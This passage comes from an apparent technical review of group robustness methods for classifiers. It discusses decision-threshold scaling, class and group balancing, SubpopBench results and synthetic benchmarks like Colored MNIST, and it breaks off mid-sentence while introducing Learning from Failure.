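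Wei and colleagues changed only the decision threshold of a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained in the ordinary way (ERM). Worst-group accuracy rose from 44.9% to 79.4% on CelebA and from 70.7% to 77.1% on Waterbirds. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell from 95.3% to 90.7% on CelebA and barely changed on Waterbirds.

### Corrections to the outputs of large networks

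The idea entered this literature in response to a finding by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues that larger networks can do worse on small groups. In *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation* (2021), Menon, Rawat and Kumar asked whether the problem was in such a network's features or only in its final classification layer. When they plotted the features, the groups formed fairly distinct clusters. The groups' output scores were also consistently shifted relative to one another, which suggested that a correction after training might be enough.

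Menon and colleagues tried two corrections that are applied after training. The first keeps the network's features and refits only the classification layer, for instance after discarding examples from the large groups. The second keeps the whole network and compares its score with a threshold *t_a* that depends on the spurious attribute, so that men and women, or land and water backgrounds, get different thresholds. On CelebA and Waterbirds, these corrections were competitive with methods that change the training, and a larger network could have a lower worst-group error once corrected.

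Their results are good evidence that the large networks had features usable for the rare groups. They are weaker evidence about how much of the original error came from a misplaced threshold, because refitting the classification layer also changes the weight of every feature, including those that encode the background.

An attribute-dependent threshold can also raise WGA more than a single threshold can. In the toy classifier, a threshold of *t_a* = *ra* + *b* cancels both the background's contribution and the offset, which raises WGA from 69.1% to 97.7%, compared with 93.3% for the best single threshold. The network's score still depends on the background, but the decision no longer does, provided that the correct background is known for each test image. Measuring the effect of the offset alone therefore requires using the same threshold for every image.

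### Seo and Han's comparison

Seo and Han ran that experiment on ERM and a range of published corrections in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024). For each class, they tried 401 constants, 1.05 raised to each integer power from −200 to 200, and kept the one with the best result on a validation set with group labels. When there were many classes, they searched one class at a time.

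Their datasets included FMoW, in which a model sorts satellite images into 62 kinds of building or land use, and the attribute is the region of the world. The table shows WGA in per cent, averaged over three runs, and group DRO's lead over ERM.

| Dataset | ERM | ERM, scaled | Group DRO | Group DRO, scaled | Lead before scaling | Lead after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 34.5 | 82.8 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 53.9 | 6.9 |
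| Waterbirds | 76.3 | 81.6 | 88.0 | 89.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| CivilComments | 54.5 | 65.5 | 67.7 | 68.8 | 13.2 | 3.3 |
| FMoW | 34.5 | 35.7 | 33.7 | 36.0 | −0.8 | 0.3 |

Scaling plain ERM's scores by a single number chosen after training closes 90% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and unscaled group DRO on CelebA, 83% on CivilComments, and 45% on Waterbirds. On FMoW there was no gap to close, because group DRO did slightly worse than ERM before scaling. Group DRO itself gains only one to two points from scaling on the first three datasets, presumably because its training has already shifted the scores by roughly the right amount.

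The large effect on CelebA is consistent with the rarity of blond hair in that dataset. Giving blond examples more weight during training had a similar effect, raising WGA to 70.6%. Scaling that network's scores then raised it to 82.7%, the same as for scaled ERM.

On CelebA, the gain in worst-group accuracy (WGA) lowered average accuracy by about three points, which is easy to miss in Seo and Han's main table. The table lists scaled ERM with a WGA of 82.8% and an average accuracy of 95.8%, but these come from different constants, each chosen to maximise its own column. Their appendix reports both accuracies for each constant. The constant chosen for WGA gives 82.1% on the worst group and 92.2% on average, compared with an average of 95.5% for unscaled ERM. (The small discrepancy between 82.8% and 82.1% is in the paper.) The constant chosen for average accuracy gives 45.0% on the worst group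 and 95.8% on average. On Waterbirds, the adjusted average stayed at 97.2%.

### The trade-off curve and robust coverage

The same network's average accuracy and worst-group accuracy both depend on the constant. Plotting one against the other for all constants gives a curve, and the usual published result is one point on it. Comparing two corrections by their published points can therefore mislead, because both points may lie on the same curve.

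To compare whole curves, Seo and Han introduced robust coverage. Set a minimum for average accuracy, find the constant with the highest WGA that meets it, and average these best values over all minimums from 0 to 100%:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=0}^{D-1}\ \max_{s}\left\{\mathrm{WGA}(s)\;:\;\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{avg}}(s)\ge \tfrac{d}{D}\right\},\qquad D=1000$$

A minimum that no constant can meet contributes zero. One can put average-group accuracy in place of WGA in the same formula.

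Coverage is a somewhat optimistic forecast of what a user would get. On CelebA, ERM has a coverage of 83.0% and its average accuracy never goes much above 96%, so some constant must reach a worst-group accuracy of about 86% or more. The constant picked on validation data reached 82.8%.

The measure is most informative for two corrections that need no group labels in training. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one and gives more weight to examples the biased network fits poorly. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network once, then trains again with extra weight on the training examples misclassified the first time. The table gives Seo and Han's results on CelebA, in per cent.

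| Method | WGA | WGA, scaled | Average-group accuracy, scaled | Robust coverage (WGA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 34.5 | 82.8 | 91.2 | 83.0 |
| LfF | 55.6 | 78.7 | 85.4 | 74.1 |
| JTT | 75.1 | 82.9 | 87.6 | 77.3 |
| Group DRO | 88.4 | 89.7 | 92.3 | 87.3 |

Without scaling, JTT leads ERM by 41 points in WGA. With scaling, the two tie on WGA, and JTT trails on average-group accuracy and coverage. LfF trails ERM on all three. Wei and colleagues got much the same result for JTT on CelebA a year earlier, using a different network. Their JTT reached a WGA of 79.7% and scaled ERM reached 79.4%, with average accuracies of 87.8% and 90.7%. On Waterbirds, however, their JTT reached 86.2% and scaled ERM only 77.1%, so the tie seems specific to CelebA.

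### Different constants for different images

Seo and Han also tested a version in which the constants vary between examples. They sorted the validation examples into 20 clusters by feature similarity, found the best constants for each cluster, and gave each test example the constants of the nearest cluster. ERM then reached a WGA of 87.2% on CelebA, 89.3% on Waterbirds, 67.0% on CivilComments and 36.2% on FMoW. The Waterbirds figure is higher than that of unscaled group DRO, although the adjusted average dropped from 97.2% to 94.1%.

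These numbers are high for a frozen network, but they no longer isolate the effect of the offset. If some clusters consist mostly of water backgrounds and others mostly of land, then separate constants act like Menon and colleagues' attribute-dependent threshold and cancel part of the background's influence on the decision. In a further experiment that supports this reading, Seo and Han trained a separate classifier to predict the attribute and chose constants for each predicted value. WGA was 88.5% on CelebA and 89.3% on Waterbirds, close to the results with clusters. The predictions did not have to be very accurate. On CelebA, a classifier trained with gender labels for 0.1% of the training images predicted gender correctly 92.6% of the time, and WGA was still 88.4%.

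All of these procedures need group labels in the validation set, so Seo and Han used CelebA to test how many labels are enough. With 10% of the validation set, a single constant for each class gave a WGA of 82.4%, about as good as with the full set. With 1%, the WGA was 79.2%, but the standard deviation between runs rose from 3.3 to 10.3 points. This increase is to be expected, because 1% of the CelebA validation set is about 200 images, of which perhaps two show blond men. The version with clusters divides those 200 images among 20 clusters, and its WGA fell from 88.7% to 60.4%.

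### What thresholds leave unexplained

Seo and Han concede that their method does not remove bias from a network's features, and add that the trained corrections may not either and may mostly adjust predictions. Their evidence does not fully support this as a general claim. On Waterbirds, group DRO without any scaling reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0%, while ERM with its best constant reached only 81.6%. Wei and colleagues found a wider gap on the same dataset, 89.9% against 77.1%. No constant applied equally to all backgrounds raised ERM to group DRO's accuracy, so group DRO must have changed something besides the offset. It may have reduced the reliance on the background or improved the recognition of birds, but group accuracies alone cannot show which.

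A better threshold may also be what a user needs. Someone who sorts portraits by hair colour and wants few errors on blond men has no reason to retrain the model, which takes more compute, if changing the threshold gives few enough of those errors.

The choice of threshold matters in medicine because a missed diagnosis and a false alarm cause different harms. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) studied networks that detect rare findings in chest X-rays. With the default thresholds, one network missed 47% of rare findings and raised 4.9 alerts for them per 100 examinations. With thresholds that could go as low as 0.05, the same network missed 27% but raised 38.9 alerts. With a floor of 0.10, it missed 31% and raised 18.2 alerts. Lower thresholds also reduced missed diagnoses in the worst-served patient group for several other networks, and group DRO at its own thresholds did not match the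 best of these results. The study describes the choice of threshold as clinical policy, which seems right because no accuracy figure can determine how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed finding.

### Tuning the baseline first

These experiments imply that a correction should be credited with reducing reliance only after comparison with an ERM baseline whose threshold has been tuned. The corrected model's threshold should also be tuned, on the same validation data. Otherwise, a correction can remove all reliance and still score below the tuned baseline. The toy classifier with *r* = 0 and its offset intact scores 84.1%, against 93.3% for the tuned baseline, but reaches 97.7% when its own threshold is tuned. After tuning, WGA depends only on the core signal *m* and the reliance *r*.

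If the tuned models tie, the rise in WGA is not evidence of lower reliance. The correction may still have reduced *r*, because a weaker core signal can offset that reduction. For example, JTT could have made a network less sensitive to gender but also worse at recognising hair. If the corrected model scores higher, *r* may have fallen, but *m* may have grown instead.

Several recent studies apply versions of this control to related measures. *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025) compared using a separate decision threshold for each demographic group with the common practice of generating artificial examples of a rare class. The separate thresholds gave 1.5 to 4% higher balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two classes. Adding them to models trained on the artificial data helped little further, and the study concludes that the two approaches are largely redundant.

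*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) includes a case in which changing thresholds lowered worst-group accuracy instead of raising it. Its groups are combinations of demographic traits, and each group contains both labels. A procedure that chose new thresholds to equalise error rates lowered worst-group accuracy by 13.3 points but worst-group balanced accuracy by only 3.2 points, so most of the apparent damage came from the threshold change. Balanced accuracy can also shift with the threshold, although the study describes it as unaffected. If the toy classifier's results are grouped by background alone, removing the offset raises the worst balanced accuracy from 84.6% to 96.3%. This increase is half the change in worst-group accuracy, and it occurs without any reduction in reliance.

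*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of thresholds with training. It studies prediction sets, which are lists of labels meant to contain the right one at a stated rate, here 90%. A label enters the set if its score passes a threshold. Coverage is the rate at which the sets contain the right label, and is unrelated to Seo and Han's robust coverage. With one threshold for all groups, an ERM model's sets contained the right label for 89% of all Waterbirds test images but for only 51% of waterbirds on land.

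Octadion and colleagues compared ERM with four corrections on Waterbirds and CelebA, using four pretrained networks. The choice of training method changed worst-group coverage by up to 36 points with a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with a separate threshold for each group. In one Waterbirds comparison, ERM with separate thresholds reached 85.4%, about the same as the 85.0% reached by refitting the last layer on group-balanced data and using a shared threshold.

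Part of this result is true by construction, as the paper acknowledges, because each group's threshold is set to give that group the stated coverage. A poor classifier can meet the target by listing both labels, which is always correct but gives the user no information. The benefit of training appeared in the size of the sets. With separate thresholds, the best correction gave the worst group smaller sets than ERM did in five of the six comparisons that Octadion and colleagues could make.

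## Experiments that separate spurious correlation from imbalance

A decision threshold is often badly placed because one label is rare in the training data. Researchers can fix this after training by scaling the scores, or prevent it by training on equal numbers of each label. Many corrections for spurious correlation also balance the labels, since giving every group equal weight usually gives every label equal weight. Some of the resulting rise in worst-group accuracy (WGA) may therefore have nothing to do with the spurious attribute.

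### Four kinds of shift

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, separate these effects by asking how the proportions of groups can differ between training and test data. They start from Bayes' theorem. If *x*_core is the core feature and *a* the attribute, the probability of label *y* for an image *x* is a product of three factors:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y)$$

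The first factor is the evidence from the bird itself, which Yang and colleagues assume to be the same in training and test data. The second is the evidence from the background, and the third is the frequency of the label. Four kinds of shift can distort the last two factors:

- **Spurious correlation:** an attribute value is much more common with one label than it is overall, in the training data but not in the test data.
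- **Attribute imbalance:** one attribute value is much rarer than another in training, whatever the label.
- **Class imbalance:** one label is much rarer than another in training.
- **Attribute generalisation:** an attribute value appears with some label in the test data but never in the training data.

To measure imbalance, Yang and colleagues use entropy, which is highest when all values are equally common. To measure correlation, they use mutual information, which is zero when the attribute carries no information about the label:

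$$H(Y)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)\qquad I(A;Y)=\sum_{a,y}p(a,y)\log_2\frac{p(a,y)}{p(a)\,p(y)}$$

Four invented datasets of 100 images each show how the measures behave. The test data for the last one also include birds on snow.

| Dataset | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land | *I*(*A*;*Y*) | *H*(*A*) | *H*(*Y*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 0.53 | 1 | 1 |
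| Attribute imbalance | 45 | 5 | 45 | 5 | 0 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Class imbalance | 5 | 5 | 45 | 45 | 0 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Missing value (snow) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, mutual information is 0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25) = 0.53 bits. The first three datasets each contain five waterbirds on land, but the background helps predict the label only in the first. A small group alone is therefore not a sign of a spurious correlation. Neither measure reflects the missing snow, so Yang and colleagues check whether any test group is missing from the training data.

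For real datasets, they rescale the measures to run from 0 to 1, dividing entropy by its maximum and mutual information by the mean of the two entropies. CheXpert, in the last row, is a set of chest X-rays that a model must classify by whether they show any disease. Its attribute combines the patient's race and gender.

| Dataset | Mutual information | Attribute entropy | Label entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
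| Waterbirds | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| CelebA | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| MultiNLI | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| CivilComments | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| CheXpert | below 0.001 | 0.85 | 0.47 |

On this basis, Yang and colleagues classify MultiNLI as having only attribute imbalance, and CivilComments as having attribute and class imbalance. By this classification, two of the four standard benchmarks for spurious correlation hardly contain one. This understates the correlation in MultiNLI, where 76% of training pairs with negation words are contradictions, compared with 33% of all pairs. Mutual information is low because negation words occur in only 7% of training pairs, even though they strongly predict contradiction. Yang and colleagues also point out that their measure ignores how easily a model can detect the attribute.

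### The arithmetic for CelebA and Waterbirds

In CelebA's training set, 15% of the people are blond. Men make up 5.7% of the blond people and 48% of the dark-haired people. The odds that a man in the training set is dark-haired are 66,874 to 1,387, or 48 to 1. These odds are the product of the class imbalance, which is 5.7 dark-haired people for each blond person, and the correlation, which makes men 8.4 times as common among dark-haired people as among blond people.

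The same calculation for the bias-conflicting groups in Waterbirds gives a different mixture.

| Group | Odds against the correct label, given the attribute | From label frequency | From the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond man | 48 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| Waterbird on land | 62 | 3.3 | 18.9 |
| Landbird on water | 5.7 | 0.3 | 19.0 |

If the attribute is independent of the core feature within each class, the evidence from the hair or the bird must outweigh these odds. In Waterbirds, the correlation lowers the odds of the correct label equally for both groups, but label frequency lowers them further for waterbirds on land and raises them for landbirds on water.

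CelebA also has only 1,387 blond men. It would have about 10,200 if gender and hair color were uncorrelated and the total numbers of men and blond people stayed the same, and about 40,700 if all four groups were the same size. A low score on blond men can thus reflect the rarity of the blond label, the small number of blond men to learn from, or the use of gender as a cue.

Balancing only the labels in CelebA makes gender a more useful shortcut for predicting hair colour. In the original data, "dark-haired" is the better guess for both genders. Once half the training examples are blond, guessing "blond" for women and "dark-haired" for men is right 71% of the time, against 50% for a constant guess. Normalised mutual information between gender and hair colour rises from 0.11 to 0.20. If class balancing raises WGA on CelebA, it does so despite strengthening this correlation in the training data.

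### SubpopBench

In a benchmark called SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues tested 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They trained more than 10,000 models, trying 16 random settings for each method and repeating the best setting with three random seeds.

In their main comparison, Yang and colleagues withheld the attribute from both the training and the validation data. Methods designed for groups could then use only classes, so group DRO, for example, trained on the worst class. The researchers wanted to imitate the usual situation in practice, but the design also works as a control for class balance. Each cell of the table gives WGA in per cent, first with class labels only and then with group labels.

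| Dataset | ERM | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 / 69.1 | 71.9 / 86.9 | 73.1 / 78.6 |
| CelebA | 57.6 / 62.6 | 69.6 / 89.7 | 68.3 / 89.0 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 / 63.7 | 59.3 / 72.5 | 61.5 / 70.6 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 / 66.8 | 64.2 / 68.8 | 64.1 / 76.0 |

The second figure in each cell is somewhat inflated because Yang and colleagues chose each model in that setting by its WGA on the test set. The ERM column suggests the inflation is 5 points on CelebA and nearly zero elsewhere. Compared with ERM in the same setting, reweighting on CelebA gains 12 points with class labels and 27 with group labels. On Waterbirds, it gains 3 points with class labels and 18 with group labels. Class balance therefore accounts for nearly half of the group-label gain on CelebA and about a sixth on Waterbirds, which fits the odds above.

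CheXpert is the clearest example of WGA rising when there is almost no spurious correlation to remove. Race and gender barely predict the label in this dataset, but one label makes up only about 10% of the images. Using class labels alone, reweighting raised WGA from 41.7% to 73.7%, and group DRO raised it to 74.7%. In a table of WGA scores, these gains would look the same as gains on Waterbirds.

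Across the 12 datasets, Yang and colleagues found consistent gains where spurious correlation or class imbalance dominated, little gain under attribute imbalance, and no overall gain where test attributes were missing from training. The result for attribute imbalance depends partly on the labels being missing, since group DRO gained 9 points on MultiNLI when it had them.

They then split each network into a feature extractor and a final classifier, and balanced the training of one part at a time. The table shows the resulting change in WGA relative to ERM, in per cent.

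| Part trained on balanced data | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Missing attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature extractor | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Final classifier | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

Balancing the final classifier helps under both spurious correlation and class imbalance, while balancing the features makes little difference. This agrees with the experiments on frozen networks, where the features were already usable for the rare groups. These results do not show that both problems have the same cause. The datasets that Yang and colleagues classify as having spurious correlations include Waterbirds and CelebA, whose labels are also imbalanced, so some of the 8.1 may come from class imbalance.

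Refitting the last layer on class-balanced validation data, without group labels, reached 89.0% on Waterbirds but only 73.7% on CelebA. The validation sets probably explain the gap. In Waterbirds, each kind of bird is already split evenly between the two backgrounds, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. In CelebA, only 6% of the blond people are men. The Waterbirds result therefore probably doesn't show that group labels are unnecessary.

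Deciding when to stop training also worked fairly well with class labels alone. Yang and colleagues compared several stopping rules with an oracle that picks the point of highest WGA on the test set. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy gave a WGA 2.4 points below the oracle's on average, while stopping at the highest overall accuracy gave one 10.2 points below. On CheXpert the gaps were 0.4 and 30.9 points. Since much of the benefit of choosing by WGA is available without knowing the groups, choosing by WGA must partly favor models that treat the classes evenly.

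### When worst-group accuracy rises and precision falls

WGA is the share of the worst group's members that a model classifies correctly. It does not directly measure precision, such as the share of people the model labels blond who really are blond. Yang and colleagues plotted WGA against the lowest precision on any label and found that one tended to fall as the other rose, which they call a fundamental trade-off.

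Their own results suggest that worst precision can rise or fall as WGA improves, depending on the dataset. With group labels, group DRO raised WGA on CelebA from 62.6% to 89.0% but lowered worst precision from 76.4% to 61.5%. On Waterbirds, reweighting by group raised WGA from 69.1% to 86.9% and worst precision from 60.7% to 77.5%.

A lower threshold for "blond" would produce the CelebA pattern by itself, since it catches more blond people and also mislabels more dark-haired ones. A threshold change could hardly produce the Waterbirds pattern. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) also supports this distinction. It is the chance that a random example of one class outscores a random example of the other, so moving a single threshold doesn't change it. With group DRO, it went from 98.4% to 98.1% on CelebA and from 91.0% to 95.5% on Waterbirds. The CelebA figure is weaker evidence of a threshold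 change than it looks, because blond men are only 180 of the 2,660 blond people in the test set, and even a large improvement on them would barely change the overall AUROC.

### Balancing by class and by group

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, had already tested whether plain balancing could match the specialised methods. They balanced either classes or groups, by subsampling or reweighting. Subsampling discards examples until every class or group is as small as the smallest. Reweighting keeps all the examples and draws those from small classes or groups more often. The table gives WGA in per cent, averaged over five runs.

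| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Classes reweighted | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Classes subsampled | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 |
| Groups reweighted | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Groups subsampled | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

Excluding MultiNLI, group DRO and reweighting by group both average 81.3%, and subsampling by group averages 82.2%. Group DRO's more elaborate training therefore brings no measurable gain on these three datasets. On Waterbirds, subsampling by group reaches 89.1% with only 224 training images, 56 from each group. The network had already learned general visual features from ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

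Reweighting by class gains 3.2 points on CelebA, compared with 4.6 for reweighting by group, and 6.2 points on CivilComments, compared with 10.7. These comparisons are rough because the standard deviations between runs are mostly one to four points. Idrissi and colleagues found no significant difference among the methods that use only class labels, except that class subsampling did poorly on CivilComments.

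Their ERM scores are far higher than those in most papers. They tried 50 combinations of settings for every method and chose both the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. With this tuning, group DRO beat ERM by 7 points on CelebA, compared with about 41 points in Sagawa and colleagues' results. When they had no group labels in validation and chose by average accuracy instead, every method lost between 10 and 24 points.

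MultiNLI is the exception. Its three labels are equally common, so there is no class imbalance to correct, and group DRO beats the best balancing method by 8.4 points. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that full balancing is too drastic for a cue that occurs in few sentences. Subsampling by group keeps only about 9,100 of the 206,175 training pairs, and training on so little text may cancel the benefit of removing the negation shortcut.

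Subsampling also depended less than reweighting on strong regularisation and early stopping. When training was restricted to weak regularisation and no early stopping, reweighting by group lost 12 points on average and subsampling by group lost 1.5. This fits the earlier explanation of why discarding examples works in large networks when reweighting them does not. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves a related result, that discarding data to equalise group sizes lowers a maximum-margin classifier's worst-group error when the data have heavy tails.

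### When class balancing fades or does harm

Idrissi and colleagues advise against subsampling by class. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that whether this advice holds depends on where the small groups are. They fine-tuned pretrained networks with standard settings and no early stopping, and on CelebA they trained for about three times as many steps as usual.

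On CelebA and CivilComments, drawing the rare class more often raised worst-group accuracy at first, but the accuracy then collapsed as training continued, ending no higher than without balancing. Multiplying the rare class's loss by a constant had the same effect. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the networks overfitted to the smallest group in the rare class. Balanced sampling on CelebA repeats each blond portrait 5.7 times as often as each dark-haired one, including the same 1,387 portraits of blond men, which the network can eventually memorise. The gain from class balancing on CelebA can therefore depend on when training stops.

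Subsampling by class avoids the repetition and gave the best result on CelebA. It keeps all 24,267 blond people and discards 82% of the dark-haired people, who are split almost evenly between men and women, so that the two classes are the same size. This raises blond men's share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%.

On Waterbirds the same procedure lowered WGA. Landbirds are the common class there, but only 184 of them appear on water. Balancing the classes by cutting landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113 leaves about 56 of those 184, so the model has fewer images from which to learn that landbirds can appear over water. Because this loss could hide a benefit from balance, the drop in WGA does not show that class balance is unimportant on Waterbirds.

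LaBonte and colleagues therefore combined the two procedures. They discarded part of the larger class, to a ratio such as 2 to 1, and then drew the smaller class more often to correct the remaining imbalance. This mixture reached 81.1% on Waterbirds and 77.6% on CivilComments, better than any of the three simple procedures. On CelebA, subsampling was still best, at 74.1%. On all three datasets, choosing a procedure by worst-class accuracy led to the same choice as using WGA.

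Class balance also changes the apparent effect of model size. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that larger networks do worse on small groups. In LaBonte and colleagues' experiments, larger pretrained networks generally had higher worst-group accuracy once the classes were suitably balanced, by up to 12 points even among networks that fit all their training data. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable balancing method, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as networks got larger.

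Even with balanced classes, the features of the smaller group in each class nearly always varied more along their main direction than those of the larger group. In the toy classifier, more noise in one group lowers that group's accuracy without changing the classifier's reliance on the spurious feature. The extra variation could therefore explain the remaining gap, but LaBonte and colleagues did not show that it lies in a direction that affects the classifier's answers.

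### A control for group composition

A correction that selects training data can change the groups' proportions without using group labels. *Mind the Tail* (Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that chooses a small training set with many uncommon visual patterns, such as unusual backgrounds. It finds these patterns with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an image's features into many separate components. The method chose 10% of the Waterbirds training images, about 480. A ResNet-50 trained on them reached a WGA of 68.6%, compared with 52.3% for one trained on a random 10%.

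Of the selected images, 18.8% were bias-conflicting, compared with 4.0% of the random ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore drew new random subsets with the same number of images from each of the four groups as their method had chosen. They also tested the trained models by replacing the background behind each bird and counting the birds that a model labelled correctly against all four replacement backgrounds.

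| Training subset | Bias-conflicting | WGA | Correct on all four backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
| Random, groups matched | 18.8% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Difficult images, groups matched | 18.8% | 52.2% | 73.7% |
| Easy images, groups matched | 18.8% | 64.0% | 85.8% |
| Proposed method | 18.8% | 68.6% | 86.5% |

Matching the group proportions accounts for 11.4 of the method's 16.3-point advantage in WGA, and for 26.6 of its 28.9-point advantage on replaced backgrounds. Most of the improvement therefore came from the group proportions rather than the choice of images within each group. The remaining 4.9 points of WGA depend on how many similar images the method is set to consult. Zhang and colleagues tried six values for this setting, and WGA ranged from 62.8% to 71.5%. Three of the six values gave a lower WGA than the matched random subset.

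The first and third rows have nearly the same WGA, but the model trained on difficult images had a 16-point higher share of birds classified correctly on every background. It probably relied less on the background but recognised some birds less well, and the two effects cancelled in WGA.

### What these controls can separate

A class-balanced baseline shows how much of a gain is possible without any information about the attribute. It needs the same tuning as the correction, and on data such as Waterbirds it should not discard the few bias-conflicting images in the larger class. A group-matched random subset tests whether a method that selects or generates data does anything beyond changing the groups' proportions. Zhang and colleagues' matched subsets copy the label frequencies along with everything else about the groups, so comparing against them does not show how much of the 11.4 points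 came from better-balanced labels and how much from a weaker correlation.

A third control could separate those two on CelebA by removing the correlation and leaving the class imbalance in place. A researcher could keep all 1,387 blond men and randomly sample 1,486 blond women, 7,917 dark-haired men and 8,480 dark-haired women. Blond people would still make up 15% of the data, but men would be 48% of each class. There would be 5.7 dark-haired men for every blond man, down from 48. If WGA rose, neither balanced labels nor additional blond men could be the reason.

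Even this design could not hold everything else constant. The blond men's share of the data would rise from 0.9% to 7.2%, and the training set would shrink from 162,770 images to 19,270. Shrinking the original data to the same size for comparison would leave only about 164 blond men.

All three controls change the training data, but reliance is a property of the trained model. A network can keep using gender after training on data in which gender doesn't predict the label, for instance because its pretrained features already mix gender with hair. Balanced training can also make the network better at recognising hair without reducing its reliance on gender. Zhang and colleagues could distinguish their two models with equal WGA only because they had also replaced the backgrounds.

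## Synthetic benchmarks that score bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples

In a synthetic dataset, the researcher adds the spurious attribute to the images and chooses how often it matches the label, so they can weaken the correlation without shrinking the training set. Papers that use these datasets rarely report worst-group accuracy (WGA) and usually pool all the bias-conflicting examples into one score instead.

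### Building the datasets

Colored MNIST adds colour to MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test greyscale images of handwritten digits. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) picked ten colours at random and paired each with a digit. Most training images of a digit have its paired colour, with small variations in shade, and the rest have one of the other nine colours. The label is the digit and the spurious attribute is the colour. Some versions, such as the one in *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026), colour the background instead of the digit.

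Corrupted CIFAR-10 is built the same way from 50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object. The attribute is a type of image corruption, such as fog, frost or pixelation, so nearly all the trucks might appear in fog.

The face dataset BFFHQ contains unedited photographs. Lee, Kim and colleagues selected them from a larger collection, FFHQ, so that age and gender would correlate (*Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, 2021). The label is "young" (ages 10 to 29) or "old" (ages 40 to 59). Nearly all the young people are women and nearly all the old people are men.

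The share of bias-conflicting training examples determines the strength of the correlation. Lee and colleagues used 0.5, 1, 2 and 5% for the first two datasets and 0.5% for BFFHQ. At 0.5%, Colored MNIST has 300 conflicting images across 90 combinations of digit and colour, or about three per combination, compared with about 33 at 5%.

### Pooled accuracies and the worst group

The usual test set contains every combination of label and attribute equally often. Aligned accuracy, *A*, is the share of its bias-aligned examples that a model classifies correctly, and conflicting accuracy, *C*, is the same share for its bias-conflicting examples. Unbiased accuracy, *U*, covers the whole test set and equals average-group accuracy. With *k* labels and *k* attribute values, one example in *k* is aligned:

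$$U=\frac{1}{k}A+\frac{k-1}{k}C$$

With ten digits and ten colours, unbiased accuracy is 0.1 times the accuracy on aligned examples plus 0.9 times the accuracy on conflicting examples. A model that uses only colour gets 100% of aligned examples and 0% of conflicting examples right, so its unbiased accuracy is 10%, the same as random guessing. In BFFHQ, which has two labels, a model that uses only gender has an unbiased accuracy of 50%. Lee and colleagues considered this inflated, so they scored BFFHQ on conflicting examples alone.

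WGA, by contrast, depends only on the worst of the 100 groups. Suppose a model misreads every red 7 as a 1 but gets 95% right in each of the other 99 groups. Its conflicting accuracy is 93.9% and its unbiased accuracy is 94.1%, but its WGA is zero.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) reports average accuracy and worst-group accuracy (WGA) on a version of Colored MNIST with five labels, five colours and 0.5% conflicting examples. ERM has an average accuracy of 20.1%, almost exactly what colour alone would give, and a WGA of 0.0%. Group DRO has an average accuracy of 90.6% and a WGA of 78.5%.

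Pooled scores are easier to interpret on these benchmarks than on natural data. In Colored MNIST, colour has nothing to do with handwriting, so red 7s and blue 7s are equally legible, and any difference between aligned and conflicting accuracy must come from the colour. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, some corruptions hide the object more than others. But each corruption is aligned with one class and conflicts with the other nine, so it makes up a tenth of both pools, and the difference in difficulty largely averages out. It does not average out of worst-group accuracy, which may just be the accuracy on the group with the most destructive corruption.

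### Learning from Failure

The earlier threshold experiments included Learning from Failure (LfF), which Nam and colleagues developed on these datasets. LfF needs no attribute labels and relies on the observation that a correlation does harm only when the attribute is easier to learn than the label. With 1% conflicting examples, a network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on the unbiased test set, compared with 96.4% after training on uncorrelated data. When Nam and colleagues trained the network to name the colour instead, it scored 99.97%. When the network was learning the digit, the loss on aligned examples fell quickly, while the loss on conflicting examples first rose.

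LfF uses this difference in timing. It trains a biased network and a main network together, repeating three operations on each batch:

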